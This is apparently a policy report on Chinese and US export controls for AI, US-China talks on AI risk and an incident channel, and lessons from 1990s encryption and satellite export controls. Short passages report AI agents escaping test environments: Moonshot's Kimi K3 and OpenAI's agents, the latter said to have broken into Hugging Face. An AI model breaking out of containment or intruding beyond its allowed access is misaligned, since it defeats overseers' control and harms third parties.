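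ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) relays a 22 October report by an account linked to China's state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to publish models and license them abroad. The companies apparently registered as a precaution. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account as saying that AI companies could continue to commercialise "as usual".

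Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated the text as a draft on 3 December. It could take much longer to become final. The draft revision of December 2022 took a year, according to Covington's *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export* (2023). *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024) notes that by then the ministries had narrowed or clarified some of the new entries on advanced technology after hearing from industry.

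### What is Beijing trying to do?

MOFCOM presents the controls as a security measure. In Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry's spokesperson warns that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack critical systems. Chinese developers have acted as if they take this risk seriously. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, but it had kept several earlier flagship models closed too, so the draft rules may not be the reason.

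Security concerns explain the list's cyber entries better than its other AI entries. Translation software for minority languages, for example, has no obvious use in a criminal attack on a power station. The draft also offers an automatic licence for publishing weights, which is the riskiest way to release a dangerous model. Its decision to leave online access unrestricted is easier to defend, because the provider keeps control of the model.

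Others see the draft rules as a bargaining tool. ChinaTalk points out that in recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies that other countries depend on China for, such as rare-earth processing. In October 2025 MOFCOM restricted rare-earth technology, including help with mining and magnet-making abroad (official text: MOFCOM's *公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025)). It cited military uses then too, but after Trump and Xi met, it suspended the measure for a year. In 2020, the government added algorithms to the catalogue while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off its models, though it isn't doing so.

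This may explain the timing, but models give China less leverage than rare earths do. A magnet factory stops when its supplies run out, whereas a company that has downloaded a model can use it indefinitely, so Beijing can withhold only the next version. Losing access to it would matter more to a start-up that needs to keep up with competitors than to one whose current model works well enough, and either could switch to another country's models. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, rejects the suspicion, saying that export controls are a sovereign right and that China's do not target any country.

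Protecting commercial know-how explains more of the AI list. Developers that publish weights usually keep their training code and data private, and the draft would control the transfer of that code and of other training methods. It also covers designs for chips and large clusters, which China has struggled to develop under American controls. The rule on foreign ownership is consistent with that aim too. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese regulators later had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk reads the new rules as requiring an export licence for a similar sale. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* openly cite preventing the "outflow of core technologies" as a reason for such updates.

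The three motives can coexist. Xi Jinping said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. But each motive would shape the final text differently. If know-how matters most, publishing weights should stay easy while selling companies or training methods gets harder. If security matters most, the automatic licence should come with tests for dangerous capabilities. A government that mainly wanted leverage would keep the rules vague and decide case by case.

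### Are the two countries' controls becoming alike?

China's threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one the United States used in its 2023 order and its Diffusion Rule, and MOFCOM says it drew on international practice. Both governments worry about AI that finds software vulnerabilities. Both also claim power over technology after it has left the country. The United States does so with chips in Malaysian data centres, and China with companies that have moved to Singapore.

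In other ways the United States and China are moving apart. The United States removed its control on model weights a month after China proposed one. In June it had cut off foreigners' internet access to two models, a kind of access that China says is not an export. If American developers are right about distillation, China's draft leaves the same gap, since a foreign competitor could query a closed Chinese model through its API and train on the answers.

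Export controls decide which foreigners get a technology, so even identical lists would not create a shared safety standard. A Chinese company could still use a model domestically even if it could not export it. The two governments have no common test for which models are dangerous, and a developer that satisfied one government would gain nothing with the other.

Company practice is a little closer to a shared standard. Tencent and Moonshot, like Anthropic and OpenAI, have limited what their models will do for an attacker, but the Chinese companies did so by weakening the models rather than vetting users. Outsiders don't know how much capability they removed or how easily someone could train it back in. Britain's AI Security Institute could help find out, since it tests both Chinese and American models. It has already found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could break out of a test environment, as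 OpenAI's agents did in July.

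## US and Chinese talks on AI risk

An AI agent that escapes from a test in Shenzhen could break into a company in California, or the other way round. The American and Chinese governments have discussed such risks on and off since 2023, mostly around summits, but have agreed on little.

### From Bletchley to Lima

Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that endorsed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but set no limits on them. The next day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with developers on testing models before release.

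The later summits did not bring the United States and China closer. China attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. In February 2025 it signed the Paris statement, which the United States refused to sign. Both signed a loosely worded declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. The same month, at a conference in Spain on military AI, about a third of the countries present endorsed principles on human responsibility for AI weapons, but neither the United States nor China did.

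US and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under President Biden.

Biden and Xi got further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The pledge was easy to make, since neither government is known to want a computer to make that decision. It still allows AI in early-warning systems, where a false alarm could mislead the human who decides.

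### Two accounts of one agreement

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry later confirmed that they had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). It was to be the first on AI under the Trump administration (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). The two sides discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

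After the Washington summit, each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the White House's list, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) contains the Chinese government's.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
| --- | --- | --- |
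| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Apart from the name, the US and Chinese wording is so close that officials probably negotiated it together. The White House also announced that the two countries had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for "applicable technologies", according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*. The name itself matters little, but the Chinese list does not mention this agreement and says "AI" throughout.

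Neither leader promised to restrain his own developers. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that China agreed (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Xi said AI's development should always be under human control. He also said the two countries compete in AI but have "even more reasons to cooperate", according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026).

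### What happened in Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised expectations for the next summit in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but said Americans "should harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

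Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The sentence describes Xi's position rather than an agreement between the two leaders. Xinhua does not mention testing methods, the incident channel or military decisions.

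The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and called it one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne quotes him describing the agreement in several ways, which differ in scope:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. This would cover a drone choosing a target.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This might not cover a single drone.
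- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human. A general could approve the operation and leave every later decision to machines.

The US government had not published its own account of the meeting by 20 November (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Trump told NBC only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). By 28 November, neither government had explained how the military commitment would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

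Bessent could still be right despite Xinhua's silence, because governments often leave things out of their accounts. Xi's phrase about human control could also cover weapons. But in 2024 Beijing did publish the pledge on nuclear weapons. The most likely explanation is that the leaders agreed in conversation on something general and never settled the wording.

### What the commitments are worth

| Commitment | Form | Can the other side check it? | Cost of keeping it |
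| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley warning, 2023 | Joint text | It contains nothing specific to check | None |
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Separate accounts of a meeting | Yes, the meeting took place | Officials' time |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Both governments' written accounts | No | Small |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Two matching lists | Yes, by attending | Officials' time |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Two matching lists | Only whether someone answers | Awkward admissions |
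| Military memorandum on crisis communication, 2026 | A promise to conclude one soon | Yes, once they sign it | Probably small |
| Exchange of testing practices, 2026 | Bessent's speech | Only what arrives, not what the other side withholds | Possibly high |
| Humans in major military decisions, 2026 | Bessent's oral claim | No | Depends on the wording |

The incident channel is the most useful item on which both governments have published a text. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital group during a test, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face in July, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American data centres and might suspect the US government. A quick call over the channel could stop China from retaliating.

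A government behind a deliberate attack would also call it an accident. A government reporting a real accident would therefore need to send evidence with its message, such as the agents' logs and the addresses they used. The other side could then check the story and block the intrusion. The two governments would also have to decide what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that they have not said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each would tell the other.

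A hotline also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Soviet Union and the United States went beyond a hotline in 1971 by agreeing to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents. Washington and Beijing have not published a comparable commitment for AI.

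### Why talk in the same week as new chip controls?

The Commerce Department filed its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said the two matters are separate and that keeping a human in charge of military operations has "nothing to do with competition".

If Bessent is right, Beijing should keep discussing AI risk even when Washington harms its interests in other areas. It did not do so with nuclear weapons, suspending arms control talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. This time, two Chinese ministries opposed the chip rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still asked for more coordination on AI safety, which is some evidence for Bessent's view.

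But Xi may have been friendly because of the chip rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump is Xi's best option. If she is right, Beijing had a reason to stay on good terms with Trump that had little to do with AI safety.

A simpler explanation is that the two governments agree only on things that require neither to give anything up. This fits the table well. It also fits the outcome on nuclear weapons in Shenzhen that day, when Trump, Xi and Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms control negotiations. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought the two sides might pick "something relatively easy", such as farm trade, to show results and build trust (Ng (2026), in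 *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The two countries have made a more demanding agreement before. In 2015, under threat of American sanctions, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security firm FireEye recorded fewer Chinese intrusions, though the decline had begun a year earlier, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the deal. Pressure can evidently produce a demanding agreement, but the agreement may not last.

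The evidence so far favours the explanation based on how much each government would have to give up. It doesn't refute Bessent, because an item that requires neither government to give up anything can't show whether cooperation on risk would survive serious rivalry. A better test will come if one government has an embarrassing accident to report while relations are bad.

Nonbinding promises can sometimes help. In the game with two firms, when each does best to match the other, a believable promise to be careful can make both careful. But such a promise is hard to believe, because a firm that intends to move fast still earns more if its rival is careful. It therefore gains by promising care and breaking the promise, and its rival knows this.

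### Should the United States be talking at all?

Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators see the talks as a sign of American weakness, claiming that Washington asked for a dialogue because it feared losing the AI race, after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Refusing to meet would not undo those partnerships, which China formed before the dialogue began. American opponents of the talks can argue that each summit gives Beijing more standing to shape the world's rules, but the United States negotiated with the Soviet Union for decades without endorsing it.

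None of the proposals above would delay American developers, so the worry that talks will slow the United States has little force so far. Trump had a similar concern in September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The worry would matter more if the talks turned to limits on training. The United States, as the leader, would then give up more than China, and neither country could confirm that the other had stopped without the kind of inspection that states accept for nuclear material.

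China might also use the talks to seek relief from export controls, as its complaints in Geneva suggest. The November rule shows that Washington can talk and tighten controls in the same week. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) similarly predicted after the Beijing summit that strategic competition would continue and that engagement would concentrate on managing tensions and limiting risks.

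### What exchanging test methods would involve

Bessent's proposal on testing would be the most valuable and is the hardest to carry out. The two governments would first have to choose a danger that both want to measure. They would then need to agree on which models to test, how much computing power and what tools to give them, and what counts as success. These details can change the result, since a model that fails a hacking task in one hour may pass it when given ten. Each side would also have to decide whether to share its results or only its methods.

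American officials would worry about giving China the test questions. The National Security Agency's cyber benchmark is classified, and China would learn from it which attacks the agency fears. A good test of hacking skill can also be used to train a better hacker. Tests of biological weapons knowledge carry a similar danger because the correct answers are hazardous.

Chinese officials would have their own secrets to protect. Honest results would reveal how far China's best models trail American ones, which could help US officials judge whether their chip controls work. The results might also expose what Chinese intelligence services can do with AI. Companies would worry about revealing their training methods, some of which the Chinese government proposed in October to control.

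In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, which gives both sides a further reason for care. An exchange would therefore be safer if it covered precautions rather than capabilities, such as how to keep an agent inside its test environment or stop a runaway one. There is a rough precedent from the 1960s, when American officials publicly described the coded locks on their nuclear weapons, which made unauthorised use less likely without making the weapons more powerful. They did so partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

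The two governments could also start modestly by agreeing on a common scale for AI incidents. Chinese guidance already sorts incidents at AI services into four grades, and American officials could compare those grades with the reports that California requires. A common scale would define what to report through the channel agreed in September, and neither government would have to reveal a model's abilities.

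### Preparations for Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. The United States, as host, has chosen new technology, energy and cutting regulation as the year's three themes. These themes do not suggest that it wants new limits on AI.

Trade has dominated the reported preparations. AsiaOne expects the two sides to decide in Miami on the tariff cuts on $30 billion of imports from each country and on the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January. They also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, and the plan could include AI. Any deal will have to hold up under a new Congress, which Democrats will control from January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group says they are signalling that they will push for stricter controls on advanced chips.

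## Encryption and satellites: two US export controls under commercial pressure

In the 1990s, American software companies and satellite makers complained that export controls were driving their customers to foreign competitors. The US government had long treated encryption and satellites as arms, but in 1996 it moved both to the civilian control list. Encryption stayed there, but Congress returned satellites to the arms list in 1999, and they remained on it until 2014.

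### What the two lists mean for a seller

The State Department keeps the US Munitions List and enforces it through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department keeps the Commerce Control List for dual-use goods. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had requested, compared the two lists as they stood at the time:

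| | Munitions list (State) | Control list (Commerce) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | Broad categories of military goods | Items above set performance limits |
| Time allowed for a decision | No limit | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | General, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high risk of diversion |
| Comparable goods from abroad | State may ignore them | Commerce must consider them |
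| Review by a judge | No | Yes |

Software companies preferred the Commerce list mainly because officials usually reviewed a product only once, while State generally required approval for each foreign customer or distributor. Satellite makers needed State's permission for much more than shipping a satellite. The Space Enterprise Council, an industry group, complained that manufacturers needed licences to talk to a customer's service centre, brief an insurer, buy foreign parts or discuss work with their own foreign employees.

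Under the export law of the time, a control failed the foreign availability test if buyers could get items of comparable quality from other countries in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Encryption and satellite companies said this was true of their products.

### Forty bits

An encryption program scrambles a message with a key, and the recipient needs a key to unscramble it. An eavesdropper who knows the method can try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys:

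- 40 bits allow 2⁴⁰ keys, or about 1.1 trillion.
- 56 bits allow 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 72 quadrillion, which is 65,536 times as many.

In 1992 the NSA and a software trade group agreed that mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could move to the Commerce list. The programs could exchange those keys using public keys of up to 512 bits. Public keys have a mathematical structure that attackers can exploit, so they must be much longer to be equally secure. Banks could get stronger products, and the foreign branches of American firms usually could too. The National Research Council found no technical basis for choosing 40 bits and concluded that the limit was probably a political compromise.

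The government wanted to delay the spread of encryption that its intelligence agencies could not break, and the licensing process also let it see what companies were developing. But 40-bit keys soon became too weak to protect data. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find the key to a Netscape order form in eight days. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with one $83,000 computer, which could have tried every 40-bit key in about 15 days. The same computer would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

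### Why Americans got weak encryption too

Companies could sell encryption of any strength inside the United States, but many didn't. Netscape sold a strong version of its browser in shops and offered a 40-bit version online, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans also took the online version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, though many would not bother.

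Companies could write a second version fairly cheaply, but marketing and supporting it cost more. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so it was often more profitable to sell all customers the version that could pass export review. The FBI told the council that the controls may have slowed the spread of encryption in the United States. That would have helped the bureau, since encryption threatened its wiretaps.

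The controls could also leave American companies exposed abroad. One multinational lost paper documents and computer files in a break-in at a customer support office in China. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install there because a Chinese company owned the site.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a way to sell strong encryption without giving up wiretaps. The Clipper chip, which the NSA designed for telephones, used an 80-bit key, which has about 17 million times as many possible values as a 56-bit key. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. During a call, the phone sent a short block of data containing the call's key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority could collect both halves, decrypt the block and listen to the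 call.

The receiving phone used a 16-bit checksum to confirm that the block was genuine. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a caller could try random blocks until one passed, which took 42 minutes on average. The call would then be strongly encrypted, but the police could not unlock it.

The government adopted the system as a voluntary standard, but few people outside government bought the phones. Foreign customers had little reason to choose a product whose keys the US government held. In 1995 the administration offered easier exports for software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved party held a copy of each key, an arrangement known as key escrow. The software industry did not like this offer much better. In the summary of its report, published by the National Academies, the council accepted the government's reasons for promoting key escrow but thought it should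 be only one part of the policy.

### Could foreigners buy it elsewhere?

By March 1996 the security firm Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones, and thought the foreign products were about as good as the American ones. The council rated the foreign products lower after reading the brochures and manuals for some of them. One British product accepted single-character keys, and an Israeli one had a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. But the council had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average.

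Most office workers used whatever encryption was built into their word processor or email program instead of buying a separate product, and a study by Commerce and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption. So the controls reduced the use of encryption abroad, but mainly among people who would not make a special effort to get it. Major powers had their own systems, and the governments of most interest to US intelligence were among the least likely to object to pirated software. The National Research Council called the effect "nontrivial" but expected it to fade, because export controls can only slow the spread of products and cannot contain knowledge.

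Lost sales were even harder to measure. Estimates of the market at stake ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to tens of billions. A company could count the bids it lost, but it couldn't know whether the controls had kept other foreign customers from contacting it. It was also unclear whether to value a lost sale at the price of the encryption or of the whole program.

The council recommended relaxing the controls gradually and making products with 56-bit keys easy to export. It thought the remaining controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt.

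### Bernstein's lawsuit and the move to Commerce

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence, and he sued in 1995. In another case, officials had required a licence to export a disk of encryption programs but not a textbook that printed the same programs in full.

In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code, the form in which people write and read programs, is speech protected by the First Amendment. In December she held that the State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking.

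President Clinton had already ordered the transfer of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department on 15 November. The Bureau of Export Administration, later renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, published the new rule on 30 December, leaving only encryption designed for military use on the munitions list. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys.

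The move to Commerce's list gave the software industry less than it seemed to, because Clinton's order exempted encryption from the rule that made Commerce consider whether comparable products were available abroad. The order stated that encryption exports could harm national security even when such products were available.

Bernstein continued his case against Commerce, and a federal appeals court ruled for him 2–1 in May 1999. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they did. The case ended in 2003 without a final decision on the licensing system. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, though it did not rule out restrictions on it.

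### The 56-bit key falls

The council had thought 56 bits enough for most commercial uses. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, a civil liberties group, announced that it had built a machine for less than $250,000 that could break the government's own 56-bit standard, DES. The machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours, having tried about a quarter of them:

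88 billion × 56 × 3,600 ≈ 18 quadrillion keys

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's (EFF's) code-breaking machine could have tried every 56-bit key in nine and a half days, and every 40-bit key in under 13 seconds. The group published the design only on paper, because putting it on the internet might have broken export law. EFF (1999) reported that in January 1999 the same machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers together found a 56-bit key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

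Officials had said that breaking one message would take months on multimillion-dollar computer networks. After the demonstration, customers knew that a small charity could do it. The US government freed 56-bit products from the key recovery condition around the end of 1998. In December 1998 it also persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits, which would have brought their limits closer to the American ones. But each member could decide how to apply the rule, and the members dropped the 64-bit limit two years later.

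By then the United States had largely given up its controls on encryption exports as well. From January 2000, companies could sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after one government review, and people could publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. Online shopping had made strong encryption a commercial necessity, Congress was considering bills to force the change, and the Bernstein case threatened the licensing system. It is hard to say which of these pressures mattered most.

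A shared encryption standard eventually came from an open competition rather than from export controls. In 2001 the US government replaced DES with the winner, a Belgian design that uses keys of at least 128 bits, and companies around the world adopted it.

### The bill arrives in 2015

Many websites continued to support export-grade encryption long after the law stopped requiring it, so that old browsers could still connect. Modern browsers never asked for it, but Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found a way to trick them into using it. They called the attack Logjam:

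1. An attacker on the network between the browser and the website changes the browser's opening message into a request for export-grade encryption.
2. The website replies with a weak 512-bit number for setting up the keys.
3. Because of a flaw in the protocol, the browser takes this for a normal reply and continues.
4. The attacker works out the key and reads or alters the traffic.

The last step was practical because most of the affected websites used one of two 512-bit numbers. After about a week of computation on one of these numbers, the researchers needed about a minute to break each connection that used it. The attack initially worked on 8.4% of the million most popular web domains and on 14.8% of mail servers that offered this kind of encryption.

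The old export rules were one of several causes. Website operators had left the weak option on for 15 years, and the protocol's designers had made a mistake. But without the export rules, nobody would have had a reason to build the weak option. Browser makers fixed the problem by refusing short keys. It isn't known how often anyone had used the attack before then.

### A launch failure in China

In 1988 the United States began allowing American satellites to be launched on Chinese rockets, which were cheap. After the Tiananmen killings in 1989, each launch needed a presidential waiver. On 15 February 1996 a Long March rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Loral, crashed near a village seconds after take-off.

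According to Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an insurance broker wanted an explanation of the launch failure before it would cover more launches. The Chinese launch company set up a review committee with experts from Loral, Loral's American competitor Hughes and several other firms, but no US officials. Hughes had also helped investigate a failed launch the year before. Everyone involved had a commercial reason to make the rocket more reliable, but the experts' advice could also help China build more reliable ballistic missiles. Loral agreed to settle for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, agreed to settle for $32 million in 2003.

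Some members of Congress blamed the administration for moving satellites to the Commerce list, but the timing doesn't support this very well. State and Commerce had shared the licensing of commercial satellites since 1992, according to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The transfer of the remaining satellites took effect in autumn 1996, months after the review had finished. Hoffner puts the crash after the transfer, but it came first. Advice about the rocket also needed separate permission, whichever department licensed the satellite.

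Congress nevertheless ordered satellites back to the munitions list in October 1998, while a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox was still investigating China's acquisition of American technology. The committee's report, published in May 1999, concluded that Loral and Hughes had given China information that could improve both its rockets and its missiles. Lewis Franklin, a missile specialist at Stanford, disputed the committee's technical claims later that year. The satellites' return to the list had already taken effect on 15 March 1999, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000).

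### Satellites without American parts

Some customers soon turned to non-US suppliers. In 2003 the operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared licensing delays, according to The Space Review. Telesat Canada also ordered from Astrium. China developed its own communications satellite and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

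In 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel went further and began advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite. Because it contained no parts on the US munitions list, it could fly on a Chinese rocket without American permission. The first one did so in April 2005. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) quotes an American executive named DeWitt, who worried that foreign competitors could use the cheap Long March rocket while his company could not.

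The satellites turned out to contain American parts after all. According to Hoffner, the State Department found that several US suppliers had sold components for the most successful model without export licences. One of them, Aeroflex, was among the companies that paid fines. By 2013 the manufacturer, now Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned the product.

### How much did the American share fall?

Several published figures for this period measure different things. Via Satellite (2000) printed figures for new contracts, while Hoffner discusses manufacturing revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) gave the Satellite Industry Association's figure for the "global market" without defining the term.

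| What the figure measures | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts for commercial geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator | 75% in 1995–1999 | 38% in the first seven months of 2000 |
| "Global market" | 75% before the new controls | 45% in 2000 |
| Revenue from building satellites | 63% in 1996–1998 | 41% in 2002–2005, then 69% in 2013 |

The contract figure is the best early evidence, because a customer who wants to avoid a licence will place the order elsewhere straight away. But it covers only seven months, and a few large orders can change the total a great deal. The revenue figures cover more years, but they count each satellite in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. Much of the revenue for 1996–1998 therefore came from satellites ordered before the 1996 transfer to Commerce. Those years also make a high baseline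 because they included launches for Iridium, an American phone network that put 88 satellites into orbit between 1997 and 1999.

Hoffner blames much of the fall on the collapse of the dot-com boom. Worldwide revenue from building satellites dropped from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999. The collapse cut into the American share because American manufacturers depended more on the satellite phone and internet companies that failed. Europe and China were also investing in their own space industries for military and economic reasons, and would probably have become stronger competitors anyway.

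The recovery is Hoffner's best argument. By 2009 the American share was close to its old level, and in 2013 it was higher than ever, although satellites were still on the munitions list. That would be hard to explain if the controls had been the main cause of the fall. His argument that satellites had almost always been under State's control before 1999 is weaker, because Commerce had been licensing some of them since 1992.

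The controls cost companies some sales. In a 2007 survey led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, 202 companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of licensing problems. This was 17% of the American space industry's foreign sales but only about 1% of its total revenue. A Commerce survey put the losses for 2009 to 2012 at between $988 million and $2 billion. Companies that wanted looser rules supplied both figures and, like the software industry, had trouble counting potential customers who never contacted them.

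### Why the rules changed in 2014

In a preliminary 2011 report, the State and Defense departments told Congress that communications satellites could, with conditions, be removed from the munitions list without threatening national security (Via Satellite, *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*, 2011). Robert Gates, the defense secretary, had argued that the controls were driving customers and some of the best engineers abroad. Congress allowed the removal in a defense law signed in January 2013, and the change took effect in November 2014.

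By then the American share had recovered and the ITAR-free satellite was gone, so foreign competition can't fully explain the timing. Hoffner suggests that the government wanted commercial business to support the industry while military budgets were falling. He also thinks the reform passed because it did not help China. Satellites moved to a new section of the Commerce list, which simplified licensing for manufacturers' other customers, but the ban on sending them to China stayed and covered even foreign satellites with a single American part.

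### What the controls may have protected

The satellite controls were meant to keep rocket expertise from China, and they probably reduced contact between American engineers and Chinese launch crews. It is hard to tell whether this slowed China down. Loral and Hughes had already advised Chinese engineers before the 1999 controls, which came too late to undo that transfer. The Long March rockets had no failures between late 1996 and 2009. The American advice may have worked, or Chinese engineers might have solved the problems without it.

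The benefits of the encryption controls are mostly secret. Intelligence agencies could read some messages that better software would have protected, which may have been valuable for several years. The harms are easier to see because they affected ordinary users, including Americans.

The two cases support different parts of the foreign availability argument. Foreign encryption software was available in sufficient quantity, since one copy could supply any number of buyers, but its quality was less comparable until foreign companies built encryption into everyday products. European satellites were comparable in quality, and European manufacturers could build enough of them for a market of a few dozen orders a year.

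The prediction that a country will relax its controls when buyers can go elsewhere fits encryption fairly well, but not satellites. Congress tightened the satellite rules when European alternatives already existed and relaxed them after American companies had won back the market. Satellite controls hurt a small number of manufacturers, and opposing them looked like helping China. The encryption rules also annoyed banks, online shops, academics and civil liberties groups, who were harder to ignore.

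### Model weights and chips

Published model weights are as hard to control as encryption software. The National Research Council pointed out in 1996 that a disk containing encryption software looks like any other disk, and that a single copy taken abroad can be duplicated without limit.

Private model weights are easier to protect than encryption was. A programmer who knows an encryption method can go abroad and write working code from memory, but nobody can memorise a frontier model, and building another one is very expensive. Companies also had to give customers a copy of their encryption software, while an AI developer can sell access to a model without handing over its weights. A control on private weights could therefore work for the months it takes open-weight models to catch up.

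Bernstein's constitutional argument may also be weaker for model weights. He wrote source code partly to explain his ideas to other researchers. Weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and people can't read them the way they read source code. A court might still protect their publication, since researchers learn from them.

The encryption case is a better guide to the harm restrictions can do. Like the export limits on browser encryption, the June 2026 restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's models affected people at home and abroad who were trying to protect themselves.

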